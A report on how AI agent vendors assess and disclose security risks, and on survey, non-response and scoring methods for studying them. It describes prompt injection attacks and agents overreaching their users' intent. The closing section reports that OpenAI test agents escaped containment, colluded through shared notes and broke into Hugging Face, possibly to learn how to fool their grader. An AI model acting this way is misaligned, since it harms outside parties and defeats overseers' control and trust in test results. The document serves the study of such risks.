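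The card for ChatGPT Agent covers compliance with OpenAI's usage policies, jailbreaks, hallucinations, fairness, biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy. Perplexity's Comet, a browser agent, had no comparable document at the end of 2025. The researchers rated Comet among the most autonomous agents in the index because it doesn't stop for approval once the user has given it a task. They found no safety evaluation of Comet, no third-party tests and no benchmark results. Perplexity had published research on resisting prompt injection, and outside researchers had found several injection flaws in Comet during 2025. Customers could not compare Perplexity's test results with OpenAI's, though Perplexity may have tested Comet thoroughly.

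For a customer worried about hijacking, the most useful figure in a system card is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an injected instruction makes the agent do what the attacker wants. A low rate can mislead without the number of attempts. If one hostile email has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 100 emails has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). The customer also needs to know whether the attackers could adapt to the defence, which tools the agent had, and whether a person had to approve its actions.

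Vendors have no common way of producing such figures. In its reply to NIST's request for information, Anthropic (2026) wrote that agent security was improving but that there was no agreed way to measure the improvement. It added that existing benchmarks tend to test models in isolation, against synthetic attacks, and in environments unlike those where customers use agents. A vendor that reports a 2% attack success rate might therefore have weaker defences than one that reports 5% after testing against more determined attackers.

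Anthropic released Claude in Chrome, a browsing agent, in stages, but its account of the release gives no threshold the agent had to meet before more people could use it. About 1,000 subscribers tried the agent first. Anthropic used what it learned from them to build safeguards, then opened the agent to all paying users. In March 2026, it still called the product a research preview. A small release limits the number of victims if something goes wrong and shows how people use the agent in practice. Without a published threshold, though, outsiders cannot tell how bad the results would have had to be for Anthropic to stop the release.

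Anthropic is more direct about the remaining risk, saying that no model will ever be perfectly robust to hostile input and that a design that depends on perfect behaviour will eventually fail. On the reading grid, the risk in Claude in Chrome is both serious and acceptable, since Anthropic restricted the release because of it but still went ahead.

### What Anthropic told the US government

When NIST asked which threats are unique to agents, Anthropic first described an agent that does harm while working within its permissions, even though nobody has hijacked it. In one example, a user tells an agent to delete "all emails from the last month and all emails from a specific person". The user means only the emails that fit both descriptions, but the agent deletes every email that fits either one.

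In another example, an agent without access to email passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. In a third, an agent barred from the personnel system works out employees' salaries from budget documents, job offers and public information, all of which it is allowed to read.

Anthropic argues that existing US guidance has no category for these cases. The standard definition of a security incident involves somebody acting "without lawful authority", but here the user granted the authority. All seven examples in NIST's guide to handling incidents begin with an attacker. A company that uses such a definition to decide what to record may log no overreach, however often it happens. Anthropic asked NIST to develop a vocabulary for these failures and called them the "central case" for agents that take consequential actions.

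The staff who handle vulnerability reports may see this differently. In May 2026, two months after this reply, Anthropic closed the report by Spira and colleagues on agents that fetch the wrong software, partly because it concerned model behaviour. That report also involved an attacker and other companies' products, so the two positions do not strictly conflict. Still, a company can call a type of failure central in a policy document while outsiders have no good way to submit an example under its reporting rules.

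Anthropic listed overreach first, but that does not make it the company's top priority. NIST had asked what distinguishes agents from ordinary software, a question that favours the newest risks. Anthropic then turned to prompt injection, memory poisoning and compromised tools. It pointed out that a tool on someone else's server can behave well until a customer approves it, then start returning manipulated content. A tool installed on the user's machine is safer in this respect, because the user can inspect a fixed version.

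#### "Largely theoretical"

In the reply, Anthropic also urged developers and deployers to prepare for threats that were "largely theoretical today". Its list of attacks came from its own research and testing, not from observed incidents. It believed that most criminals could still earn more from phishing or ransomware than from attacking agents, but expected this to change as companies gave agents more valuable data and wider permissions.

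Anthropic used "theoretical" in the weaker sense, for attacks that work but have few known victims. It still wanted companies to build defences while attackers were busy elsewhere. But a month earlier, it had declined to fix the flaw that LayerX found in Claude Desktop Extensions.

#### What remains unsolved, and what falls to the deployer

Anthropic described permissions between agents as a significant unsolved problem. If one agent hands a task to a second, it is unclear which permissions the second should inherit, or whether it may pass them on to a third. A hijacked agent can also influence the agent that gave it the task, which is likely to trust its report more than it would trust a random web page. Meged's attack on OpenAI's workflow exploited much the same weakness.

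Anthropic listed established precautions for deployers, including sandboxes, narrow permissions, monitoring and audit logs. It argued that the damage a failure does depends more on the surrounding software and the environment than on the model.

This is sound engineering and convenient for a company that sells models, since customers often control the environment. But they do not always control it, and Anthropic had shipped its own Desktop Extensions without a sandbox. In its reply, it advised users to test any connector from outside its reviewed directory in a sandbox before giving it access to real data. That is a demanding precaution for people who install add-ons with one click.

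Anthropic also acknowledged that user approval has limits, because people start clicking through the prompts when an agent takes hundreds of actions in a session. Its research on Claude Code found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic concluded that users had changed how they supervise the agent rather than supervising it less. That is plausible for ordinary mistakes, which a programmer can notice and correct, but less reassuring for prompt injection, because the attacker tries to hide the attack from the user.

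### What other vendors put first

More than 80 organisations sent NIST substantive replies. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), written for the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, summarises the replies and calls indirect prompt injection the consensus choice for the greatest threat. Perplexity, the Frontier Model Forum and the security companies Elastic and CrowdStrike all argued that an agent needs at least one deterministic barrier outside the model, meaning a rule that ordinary software enforces in the same way every time. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) points out that the models that agents run on are often non-deterministic, which is why the model cannot provide such a barrier itself.

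Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say that the advice in *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, a lightly adapted version of Perplexity's reply to NIST, draws on running agents for millions of users. Yet in their index, Staufer and colleagues had found no documented sandboxing or containment for Perplexity's Comet beyond its defences against prompt injection. Perplexity may have had other, undocumented barriers, or may have added some between December and March. Either way, it gave NIST more information about how such products should work than it gave customers about its own.

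Other replies covered what can go wrong without an attacker. Docusign, the contract-signing software company, described an agent renewing a $1 million contract with no human checkpoint, a costlier version of OpenAI's subscription renewal example. Microsoft agreed with Anthropic that official definitions of an incident do not fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. One of the IBM developers had set a minimum of 80% reliability, but researchers at Princeton argued that agents in critical infrastructure need 99.9% to 99.999%, which allows between one failure in 1,000 tasks and one in 100,000.

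A vendor's reply may also reflect what it sells. Okta, which sells identity management, wants each agent to have its own digital identity. Elastic, which sells monitoring software, proposed a security centre that watches agents and isolates suspicious ones. Both may be good ideas, and companies should know the problems they work on every day. But Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that several companies are promoting their own approaches to agent identity, and that the company whose design NIST adopts would gain a lasting advantage.

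The replies are also lobbying in a broader sense. Riggs and colleagues report that respondents wanted the government to provide guidance, help companies share information and promote standards. Trade associations asked for the guidance to be voluntary, and Anthropic preferred shared measurement to prescriptive technical mandates. A company that takes this position has a reason to present the threats as serious enough to deserve government help but manageable without binding rules. Its technical claims may still be right, but the tone of its reply is weak evidence of how worried its engineers are.

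### The industry's own summary

In June 2026 the Frontier Model Forum named "misaligned agent actions" as the chief challenge and described access to private data as equally concerning. It uses "misaligned" for any consequential action outside the agent's intended scope, whether the cause is a bad instruction, a prompt injection or a series of small errors. Because the term covers both hijacking and overreach, the ranking does not show which of the two worries the forum's members more.

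The forum then lists prompt injection, memory poisoning and compromised tools, as Anthropic had done in March. The forum's list doesn't independently confirm Anthropic's, because Anthropic belongs to the forum and the brief cites Anthropic's reply and repeats parts of it almost word for word.

The brief assigns model developers the unsolved problems of injection, memory poisoning and safer tool use, and makes deployers responsible for established controls such as sandboxes, narrow permissions and logs. This division is reasonable when a company runs an agent on its own machines. But a small firm that subscribes to a browser agent in the vendor's cloud can choose what the agent may access and cannot rebuild its sandbox.

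One design in the brief, CaMeL, would move more of this work back to developers. It turns the user's request into a small program and tracks where every piece of data came from. If the user asks the email assistant for a summary, a stranger's message can supply text for the summary but cannot add a step that sends mail. The program's rules enforce this limit whether or not the model recognises the attack. The forum says that deterministic controls alone may not balance security and usefulness well, so it recommends adding filters that catch many attacks but not all.

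The forum's list of open problems includes permissions that expire when a task ends, monitoring that respects users' privacy, and shared tests of whether an agent is reliable when nobody is attacking it. The forum also warns that human approval may create only the "illusion of oversight" if users click through without reading. Meta's Rule of Two relies on supervision for the riskiest agents, so this problem affects one of the industry's main ways of making risky agents acceptable.

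### Risks that large companies mention

Some agent vendors are among the world's largest listed companies, which also discuss AI risks in annual reports and corporate policies. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined 539 such documents from the 100 largest companies by market value and another 100 drawn at random from the next 900. A language model searched passages for 24 kinds of AI risk, and human reviewers checked the result for each company. The study counted a company as having "acknowledged" a risk if it recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response.

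Among the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk. Thirteen of the 100, including Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba, develop general-purpose AI. Eleven of these 13 (85%) acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only two (15%) acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI that acts against the goals or values of the people it is supposed to serve. Misalignment is the closest of the 24 risks to overreach. The gap between 85% and 15% is large, but it is a difference of nine companies.

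There is a similar gap in the risks nearest to agent security, where companies seem more willing to discuss how others could misuse AI than to discuss weaknesses in their own systems. Of the 100 largest companies, 35 acknowledged that people could use AI for cyberattacks or weapons, while 15 acknowledged that AI systems themselves have exploitable vulnerabilities. Only one mentioned risks from several agents interacting.

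Saeri and colleagues also compared these statements with the judgements of 272 experts. They found no clear relationship between how severe the experts thought a risk was and how many companies acknowledged it. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the two orders matched and −1 if they were reversed, was −0.16 (95% confidence interval −0.54 to 0.28). Companies were also no more likely to acknowledge the risks that the experts held them most responsible for addressing.

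The sample omits OpenAI and Anthropic because neither was a listed company when the researchers drew it. The study also excluded model cards and other documents about individual models, which is where the laboratories discuss alignment. A company could publish a long report on a model that deceives its testers and still be recorded as not mentioning misalignment, if its annual report and policies did not cover the subject. The results therefore do not show that AI developers care more than five times as much about discrimination as about misalignment.

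The method also gives one sentence in an annual report the same weight as a team of 100 engineers. Companies have legal and commercial reasons to mention some risks whether or not they spend much on them. For example, companies have faced lawsuits and regulation over discrimination for decades, so their lawyers know how to write about it. A company may also work hard on a weakness but not disclose it, to avoid helping attackers or competitors. Saeri and colleagues found that 71 of the 100 largest companies reported some measures against AI risks but rarely said which risk a measure was meant to reduce.

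The IBM interviews show how far public statements can differ from developers' concerns. Hardly any developers chose fairness as a main concern, while about half chose privacy and security. The two studies cover different people and questions, so their numbers are not directly comparable. But if Lee and colleagues had read only corporate reports, they would probably have expected fairness to rank above privacy and security.

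## How far can surveys be trusted, and what does silence mean?

Researchers can study how vendors rank the risks of agents through questionnaires, interviews, public documents or vendors' answers to vulnerability reports. These methods draw on different people inside a company, who have different reasons to slant what they say.

| Method | Who gets into the sample | Who speaks for the company | What can pull the answer away from practice |
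|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Companies or individuals that choose to reply | Whoever fills in the form | Vague questions, guesses about other teams' work, the wish to look responsible |
| Interview | People willing to talk, often found through contacts | One developer or manager | Fear of being identified, loyalty to the employer |
| Coding of public documents | Companies that publish something the researchers can find | Lawyers, marketing staff and technical writers | Legal advice, reputation, what customers ask to see |
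| Answers to vulnerability reports | Companies whose products a researcher chose to attack | Staff who sort incoming reports | The wording of the bounty rules, standard replies, fear of admitting a fault |

Everyone who fills in a questionnaire answers the same questions, so the answers are easy to count, but the researcher can't find out what a respondent meant by "serious". An interviewer can ask, as the interviewers at IBM did when developers ranked risks on a whiteboard. But interviews take far more time, so they usually cover a few dozen people.

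Anyone can check the coding of public documents. For the AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues assigned each of seven experts particular fields across all the agents, and a second person reviewed every entry. They settled disagreements in only 37 of 1,350 fields (2.7%), which suggests that trained readers understand the documents in the same way.

Vendors' answers to vulnerability reports are the closest of the four to a real decision, because the vendor is responding to a particular attack and may have to pay for it or fix it. But they cover only the flaws that researchers looked for.

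Legal advice can affect what vendors disclose. A lawyer may remove an admitted weakness from a public document because a customer could later use it in a lawsuit, while an engineer might describe the same weakness in a confidential interview. A difference between the two sources may therefore reflect the company's effort to limit its liability rather than a disagreement about the weakness.

### The answer depends on who fills in the form

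Survey results can vary widely with the choice of respondent. Ponemon Institute surveyed AI buyers and users for *Managing Risks and Optimizing the Value of AI, GenAI & Agentic AI* (2026). According to Security Management, 65% of top executives said their organisation had tools or processes to respond to misuse that results in data leaks and prompt injections, compared with 35% of staff and technicians.

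The executives may know about tools that the technicians never see, or the technicians may know that the tools don't work. Either way, the overall result depends on the mix of respondents. If 65% of executives and 35% of technicians say yes, the overall figure is 41% when executives make up 20% of the sample (0.2 × 65 + 0.8 × 35) and 53% when they make up 60%.

A survey of vendors would usually collect one answer per company, so this kind of gap would not show up. A researcher could put the same questions to two people at each vendor, one who builds the agent and one who handles vulnerability reports. If they often disagree, the answers depend on the respondent's role as well as on the risks.

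Ponemon's question also combines data leaks with prompt injection, so a respondent whose company can detect leaks but has no defence against prompt injection cannot answer accurately. For many ratings, Ponemon used a scale from 1 to 10 and reported the share of respondents who chose 7 or higher, so a change from 6 to 7 affects the result as much as a change from 1 to 10.

### A better question

Suppose a researcher asks vendors, "How serious is prompt injection for your company, from 1 to 10?" One vendor might answer 7 because an attack is likely but would do little damage. Another might answer 7 because an attack is unlikely but could ruin a customer. A third might answer 7 because that's how serious the problem was before they fixed it.

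A better item describes one event and asks separately about its likelihood, its impact and the decision taken:

*A stranger sends an email with hidden instructions to a customer who uses your assistant on its default settings. The assistant forwards the customer's private messages to the stranger.*

- **Likelihood.** How likely is this to happen to at least one customer in the next 12 months? (Below 1%; 1–10%; 11–50%; above 50%; we have not estimated it.)
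- **Impact.** If it happened, what is the worst damage that one customer could realistically suffer? (Little or none; some lost working time; exposure of confidential data; a loss that threatens the business; we have not assessed it.)
- **Decision.** What had your company decided about this risk by 1 October 2026? Choose all that apply. (Fix it; restrict the feature or delay its release; warn users; leave the settings to customers; take no further action; we have not discussed it; we cannot disclose this.)

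The three parts roughly match the reading grid. A very low likelihood is close to "theoretical", although a follow-up question is needed to establish whether the estimate rests on tests, incidents or judgement. A severe impact suggests "serious", and a decision to take no further action means the vendor accepts the risk. A vendor could choose "below 1%", "a loss that threatens the business" and "take no further action" without contradiction, but a single rating would hide that combination.

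Naming the settings and the date keeps respondents from imagining different products. Without the options "not estimated", "not discussed" and "cannot disclose", vendors that have no view would leave the question blank, and so would vendors that have one but can't share it.

Companies can still be tempted to give a flattering answer to a question worded this way. The researcher can check part of the decision against release notes and default settings, and can ask when the company made it. The likelihood is much harder to check, and a company that has already chosen to leave a risk in place has a reason to give a low estimate of that risk's likelihood.

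### Surveys of buyers

Some of the most quoted figures on agent security come from surveys of companies that buy and use agents. These figures are evidence of what customers fear and how well they prepare, but people often cite them as if they described the companies that make agents.

In the Ponemon Institute report, the main reason for not adopting agentic AI is a lack of proper risk and security controls, cited by 43% of respondents. This finding follows a statement that 19% of organisations have no plans to adopt agentic AI. If only respondents from those organisations answered the question, the 43% represents about 8% of the whole sample (0.19 × 0.43). Security Management presents the figure more broadly, as nearly half of respondents saying that their organisation lacks the controls to manage agentic AI, but neither version describes what vendors think.

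A similar figure comes from Riskonnect (2025), which sells risk-management software. It reported that 59% of risk leaders said their organisations were considering agentic AI for their operations or products, and that 55% of those leaders had not formally assessed the risks. Leaders in both groups therefore made up about 32% of everyone surveyed (0.59 × 0.55).

SC Media's *Many companies say they haven't assessed agentic AI risks* reports the 55% figure but omits that it covers only companies considering agents. In the same article, a security engineer concludes that more than half of businesses are exploring agents without evaluating the dangers. The correct figure is about a third, and even that may overstate the problem, since a company that is only considering agents may not have chosen one to assess.

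The sample was also small. Riskonnect's *Addressing the New Realities and Risks in 2025 and Beyond* (2025) covers more than 200 risk, compliance and resilience professionals worldwide. With 200 respondents, the 32% would be about 65 people. Some may work for companies that plan to put agents into their own products, and so may become vendors, but the survey does not separate these companies from those that only want to use agents.

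Many buyers also struggle to judge what vendors have done. When Ponemon asked about the challenges of deploying AI, 32% of respondents said they lacked the expertise to validate vendors' claims. Respondents could choose only three challenges, so the real share may be higher.

Still, buyer surveys can help explain vendors' behaviour. Developers at IBM ranked risks higher when clients asked about them, so a widespread fear among buyers may eventually change what vendors fix. A researcher would need evidence from the vendors themselves to show that this had happened.

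### How many vendors answer?

Vendors often do not reply when researchers contact them. Before publishing the AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues gave companies four weeks to correct the entries on their agents. They report that 23% had responded in some form by publication and that "only 4/30" had provided substantive comments.

The 23% could refer to agents or to companies, since seven of 30 agents and five of 22 companies both round to 23%. There are fewer companies than agents because OpenAI has five agents, Google three, and Anthropic and Perplexity two each.

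The number of substantive comments is given out of 30, which suggests that it counts agents. If four agents received such comments, the rate is 13%. If the figure instead means four of the 22 companies, the rate is 18%. The choice of unit can matter even more when one company has several products. For example, a reply from OpenAI about all its agents would cover 17% of the agents but come from 5% of the companies.

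The response rate was higher for the previous edition, in 2024. Staufer and colleagues attribute the fall to their narrower choice of agents, because the 2024 edition included agents from academic research groups, which replied often. If they are right, the lower rate does not mean that companies became more secretive.

Other figures come from reports of working attacks. In *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025, revised 2026), Wu, Nan and colleagues disguised hostile emails as messages about mail-server faults and hijacked all 63 email applications they tested. They reported their findings to 67 vendors, four of which make frameworks for building agents.

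| Vendors contacted | Number | Acknowledged the risk | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent frameworks | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Email applications | 63 | 18 | 29% |
| All | 67 | 22 | 33% |

The difference between the groups is probably not due to chance. If framework vendors acknowledged reports at the same rate as application vendors, the probability that all four would do so is less than 1% (0.29⁴ ≈ 0.007). The difference may be because popular frameworks have public code and established ways to report a flaw, while some applications come from companies with no security staff. A researcher who contacted only the framework vendors would have concluded that vendors always respond.

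The 45 vendors that had not acknowledged the risk were not necessarily silent. Wu and colleagues describe the remaining reports as under review or being fixed, without saying how many were in each state. Acknowledgement also did not guarantee a fix, since the reports had led to 16 CVEs and the flaws behind them were still unfixed at publication. Wu and colleagues therefore withheld the CVE numbers and the vendors' names, which protects users but prevents outsiders from following up.

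The two response rates also measure different things. Commenting on an index entry takes some staff time and may improve the company's public image, while acknowledging a reported vulnerability creates pressure to fix it and may worry customers. A company could reasonably ignore the index and answer every vulnerability report, or do the reverse.

### How wrong can the average be?

A low response rate does not by itself make a survey wrong. The error depends on how many vendors are missing and how much they differ from the ones that replied:

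respondents' mean − true mean = non-response share × (respondents' mean − non-respondents' mean)

The error from non-response equals the share of vendors that didn't reply multiplied by the gap between the two groups' answers, because the true mean is a weighted average of the two groups. Suppose a researcher sends the question about hijacked email assistants to 30 vendors and four reply. Three of the four (75%) call the risk serious. Suppose 13 of the other 26 (50%) would have said the same. The non-response share is 26/30, or about 0.87, and the gap is 25 percentage points, so the survey overstates the true share by about 22 points (0.87 × 25). Counting all 30 vendors gives the same result, since 16 of 30 is 53%, which is 22 points below 75%.

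If the vendors that didn't respond held the same views as those that did, even this tiny survey would be accurate. The researcher can calculate the share of vendors that didn't respond, but not how much their views differ from the respondents' or in which direction. Vendors with good defences may be more willing to answer, while those that take the risk most seriously may also have the strictest lawyers, who could stop them from answering.

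A researcher who knows nothing about the missing vendors can still calculate worst-case bounds. In the invented survey, three vendors called the risk serious. If none of the 26 that didn't answer agrees, the true share is 3/30, or 10%. If all of them agree, it is 29/30, or 97%. The responses therefore rule out very little, even though 75% of the vendors that answered called the risk serious.

A higher response rate narrows the bounds. If 20 of the 30 vendors reply and 15 call the risk serious, the result is again 75%, but the true share must lie between 50% (15/30) and 83% (25/30). The researcher can now say that at least half of the vendors regard the risk as serious. An ordinary margin of error does not guarantee this, because it accounts for chance in sampling but not for vendors that have a reason not to reply.

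A follow-up can help more than a larger mailing. The researcher could pick six of the 26 missing vendors at random and try hard to reach them by phone or through personal contacts. If all six answer and two call the risk serious, the best estimate for the missing group is 33%, and the estimate for all 30 vendors falls from 75% to 39%. Six answers leave a lot of uncertainty, but they are the only direct evidence about the vendors that did not answer the first request.

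The same bounding method applies to the email-agent study. Of the 63 application vendors, 18 acknowledged the risk, and the study reports no refusals. The share that regards the risk as real could therefore be anywhere from 29% to 100%. It would be wrong to report that the other 45 vendors (71%) deny the risk.

### "None found" and "none"

A missing statement in a public document is a form of non-response. The AI Agent Index uses "None found" when its researchers found no public information, "None" when they confirmed that a feature or practice was absent, and "Not applicable" when the field doesn't fit the agent.

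An entry of "None" for sandboxing means that the agent has no sandbox. If the entry is "None found", the agent may have an excellent one that the vendor has never described, or the researchers may have missed a description because they relied on English and Mandarin sources. Of the five agents from companies incorporated in China, only one had a published safety framework and only one listed compliance with a standard. Staufer and colleagues point out that the other companies may have followed such standards without documenting it publicly.

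The index's overview chart uses the same colour for "None" and "None found", and 227 of the 1,350 fields have that colour. Counting them therefore doesn't show how many safeguards are known to be missing. The individual entries are more useful for that.

The index documents sandboxing or similar isolation for nine of 30 agents. That 30% is correct as a measure of disclosure, but it is only a lower bound on the share of agents that have such isolation. Unless some of the other 21 are confirmed to lack it, the true share could be as high as 100%.

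Sending draft entries to vendors was a sensible way to check the "none found" results, because a company could supply a missing document or confirm that there was none. But few replies were substantive, so most of the gaps remained. The researchers also kept the correspondence confidential, which may have encouraged companies to be frank but means readers cannot see which ones replied.

### What a vendor's silence may mean

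When a vendor does not answer a survey, a request for correction or a vulnerability report, there are at least six possible explanations, with very different implications for how it ranks the risk.

| Explanation | What it implies about the vendor's view | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The message reached nobody | Nothing | The email bounced, the vendor lists no security contact, or it replies quickly through another channel |
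| Nobody has time to answer | The vendor may never have assessed the risk | Other reports and ordinary bugs also wait for months |
| Lawyers advised against replying | The vendor may think the risk is serious | It answers confidential questions but not public ones, or repairs the flaw without comment |
| The vendor disagrees with the report | It may consider the risk theoretical or the behaviour intended | Its documentation describes the behaviour as a feature, or it has refused similar reports |
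| The vendor does not care | It accepts the risk, perhaps without much thought | Staff opened the report and answer other messages promptly, but the product stays the same |
| A fix is under way | It considers the risk serious | It asks the researcher to delay publication, or later releases a fix or an advisory |

No single row should be the default explanation for silence. In the study of 264 AI vendors, 96 had no channel for security reports, so a missing contact is common enough to rule out early. A researcher can check by writing to a second address and asking only for confirmation of receipt. If the vendor confirms receipt but says nothing more, the remaining explanations concern what its staff did with the message.

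Running the attack again is often more informative than sending another reminder. If the attack no longer works after three months, the vendor may have quietly fixed the flaw, or it may have switched to a newer model that happens to resist that wording. To find out which, the researcher can try several versions of the attack and look for a new check in the software around the model. If the attack still works, the vendor may be slow to fix the flaw or may have decided not to fix it.

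Disagreement and indifference are particularly hard to tell apart, because the product looks the same in both cases. A vendor's past answers can help. If it told another researcher that such attacks require the user's consent, it probably has a view about who is responsible, but it may not have one if it has never discussed the subject in its documentation or replies.

Four weeks may be enough for one employee to correct a product description, but not for a company whose lawyers have to approve every outside statement. Repairs can take even longer, as Anthropic's three months of exchanges with the researcher Elad Meged showed. Researchers should therefore report when they sent a message, when they stopped waiting and what they counted as a reply.

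Silence in a policy also differs from silence in response to a report. The 115 vendors whose policies did not mention AI had not refused anything. A vendor that does not answer a report of a working attack has had a much clearer opportunity to state its position.

A vendor may be silent for several reasons at once. An engineer may be working on a fix while a lawyer prevents anyone from announcing it, and the person who receives the researcher's emails may know about neither. In that case, it makes little sense to infer the vendor's view from its silence, because the company has not formed a single view.

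### Should missing evidence count against a vendor?

The security company Adversa AI thinks buyers should take a vendor's silence into account. Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov (2026), who all list Adversa as an affiliation, scored 100 agents in ten classes in *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*. In *The AI risk quadrant for agents* (2026), the company suggests using the scoring criteria as a questionnaire for vendors. It tells buyers that if a vendor cannot answer with evidence, "that absence is your answer".

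Adversa AI scores five kinds of defence from 0 to 3: filtering what the agent reads, isolating it, controlling its actions, filtering its output and monitoring it. Its *AIRQ Introduction* explains that the quality of the evidence limits each score. A defence can receive 3 only if outsiders can verify it, for example through published tests or open code. It can receive at most 2 if the evidence is detailed vendor documentation, and at most 1 if Adversa can only infer it from the agent's design. With no evidence, the score is 0.

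The total for defence, D, runs from 0 to 15. Adversa combines it with attack surface, A, which measures how exposed the agent is, and blast radius, B, which measures how much damage a hijacked agent could do:

score = B × (A × D/7 + 5) / (A + 5)

A higher score means that a company can adopt more of the agent's capabilities because its defences match them. Take a hypothetical agent with excellent defences of all five kinds, an attack surface of 5 and a blast radius of 6. Its score depends on what the vendor has made public:

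| Best evidence for all five defences | Defence total | Score | Adversa's suggested reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can verify them | 15 | 9.4 | Minimal risk |
| Detailed vendor documentation | 10 | 7.3 | Minimal risk |
| Inference from the design | 5 | 5.1 | Low risk |
| None | 0 | 3.0 | High risk |

A low survey score can mean that an agent is poorly defended or that its vendor has published little about its security.

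Neelou defends this choice in Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar*, saying the method is meant to reward transparency and to mimic how large companies choose vendors. He uses "independent verification" to mean evidence from public sources, not confidential vendor documents. That makes the scores reproducible, but a large customer can often see documents that Adversa could not count.

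#### What the 83% measures

The report's best-known figure is that 83% of claimed defences are not publicly verifiable. According to Neelou and colleagues, public evidence such as published research, inspectable code or documented compliance backs only 17% of the points they awarded for defence. The other points rest on weaker grounds, such as the vendor's own documentation. This does not mean that 83% of defences fail or that 83% of vendors are hiding something. The percentage also excludes defences with no evidence at all, because they receive no points, so it could understate how much remains unknown.

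A vendor may try to fill the gap with a compliance certificate. Neelou and colleagues found almost no correlation between vendors' certifications and the strength of their agents' defences when they excluded monitoring. Most agents in the AI Agent Index have some such certification, so a buyer probably learns little about an agent's security from it.

#### Known flaws and clean records

Adversa treats missing evidence differently when it scores the attack surface. A published flaw can add up to two points to one of the ten factors in that score, while the absence of known flaws subtracts nothing. This sensibly avoids rewarding an agent that nobody has tested. Neelou and colleagues also advise buyers to read a clean record as "unexamined, not safe", since agents that receive more scrutiny accumulate more known flaws.

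The untested agent still has an advantage because it avoids the penalty. So does an agent whose vendor fixes flaws without publishing an advisory, as several vendors of coding agents reportedly did. If two agents have the same weakness and only one vendor discloses it, that vendor gets the worse attack-surface score.

Oddly, a larger attack surface raises the combined score when the defence total is above 7. In the example with a defence total of 10, increasing the attack surface from 5 to 6 raises the score from 7.3 to 7.4. Adversa intends this to reward capability that comes with strong defences, but known flaws also increase the attack surface. A newly published flaw could therefore improve an agent's combined score, unless Adversa also lowered its rating of a defence because of the flaw. Buyers would do better to look at the three measures separately.

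#### Buying an agent and estimating a belief

The opposing view is that silence supports no conclusion, because a document can be missing whether the defence is strong, weak or absent. The right view depends on what someone wants to decide.

Suppose a buyer is choosing between two email assistants. One has a sandbox that outsiders have tested. The other's vendor doesn't say whether it has one, and the buyer considers both possibilities equally likely. A breach would cost $1 million, and its yearly probability is 1% with a sandbox and 5% without. The expected cost is $10,000 a year for the tested assistant and $30,000 for the other (the average of $10,000 and $50,000). Even without assuming that the other assistant lacks a sandbox, the buyer should prefer the tested one unless the other's lower price or better features are worth at least $20,000 a year.

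Penalising silence can also encourage disclosure, because vendors with good defences will have a reason to supply evidence if enough buyers ask for it. The buyer should ask directly before applying the penalty, since the vendor may be willing to share test results under a confidentiality agreement. A refusal at that stage is a stronger warning sign than missing information on a website. Even then, a strict rule will sometimes exclude a secure agent because its small vendor can't afford an outside test.

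A researcher who wants to know how many agents have a sandbox cannot use the buyer's rule. That rule counts an undocumented sandbox as no sandbox, so the researcher would conclude from the nine documented cases in the AI Agent Index that 70% of agents have none. The researcher should instead report the unknown cases separately and give upper and lower bounds on the share of agents with a sandbox.

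Silence can still carry some information. Vendors have published results of internal safety tests for five of the 30 agents in the index. Suppose they have tested 15 of the 30. Of the 25 agents without published results, ten would be tested and 15 untested. An agent without published results would therefore have a 60% chance of being untested, compared with 50% for an agent picked at random from all 30. Silence would be only weak evidence that an agent is untested, because vendors would not have published results for most of the agents they tested. If they had published results for 14 of the 15, the chance would be 94% (15 of 16).

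That reasoning works less well for what a vendor believes than for whether it has tested its agent, because a strong belief can make the vendor either more or less willing to talk. A vendor that considers prompt injection serious might publish a detailed warning, or it might say nothing until it has a fix so that attackers don't learn about the flaw. Unless a researcher knows which response is more common, an unanswered letter does not show whether the vendor considers the risk theoretical, acceptable or serious.

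## What makes a vendor start treating a risk as serious?

Outsiders can learn more from a vendor's actions than from its silence, especially when both the action and the event before it are dated. A vendor might restrict an agent, delay a model or warn the public because a researcher has demonstrated an attack, someone has suffered a real incident, customers or regulators have applied pressure, or the vendor's own test results have crossed a limit that the vendor set beforehand. In the summer of 2026, several of these events happened within weeks of each other at OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies published unusually detailed accounts of what they knew and when they acted.

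### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release, could attack software. It ran them as agents with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. The agents got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. This was overreach, because the agents were trying to pass the test and no outsider had hijacked them.

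METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff to OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

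The two investigations differ on what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face. OpenAI says in its August 2026 technical report that they were looking for the solutions to their tasks. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. If METR is right, hiding the answers better would not have removed the motive. OpenAI and METR agree that impossible tasks played a large part. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

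OpenAI's containment depended on a shared internal store of software packages. The agents had no direct internet access, but some needed packages, so OpenAI let them fetch copies from the store and gave many of them the same credentials. In effect, it assumed that the store would only supply packages, but agents also used it to leave each other notes and to get out of containment. OpenAI says it had balanced security against usefulness based on how it understood the threat at the time.

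That understanding had reasons to change well before July, as the dates in OpenAI's report show.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Used a flaw in the package store to reach the internet | An internal team noticed forbidden internet access at about this time; the report mentions no halt |
| 27 June | Scanned the research network | On-call staff traced the scan to the test and advised that it need not stop |
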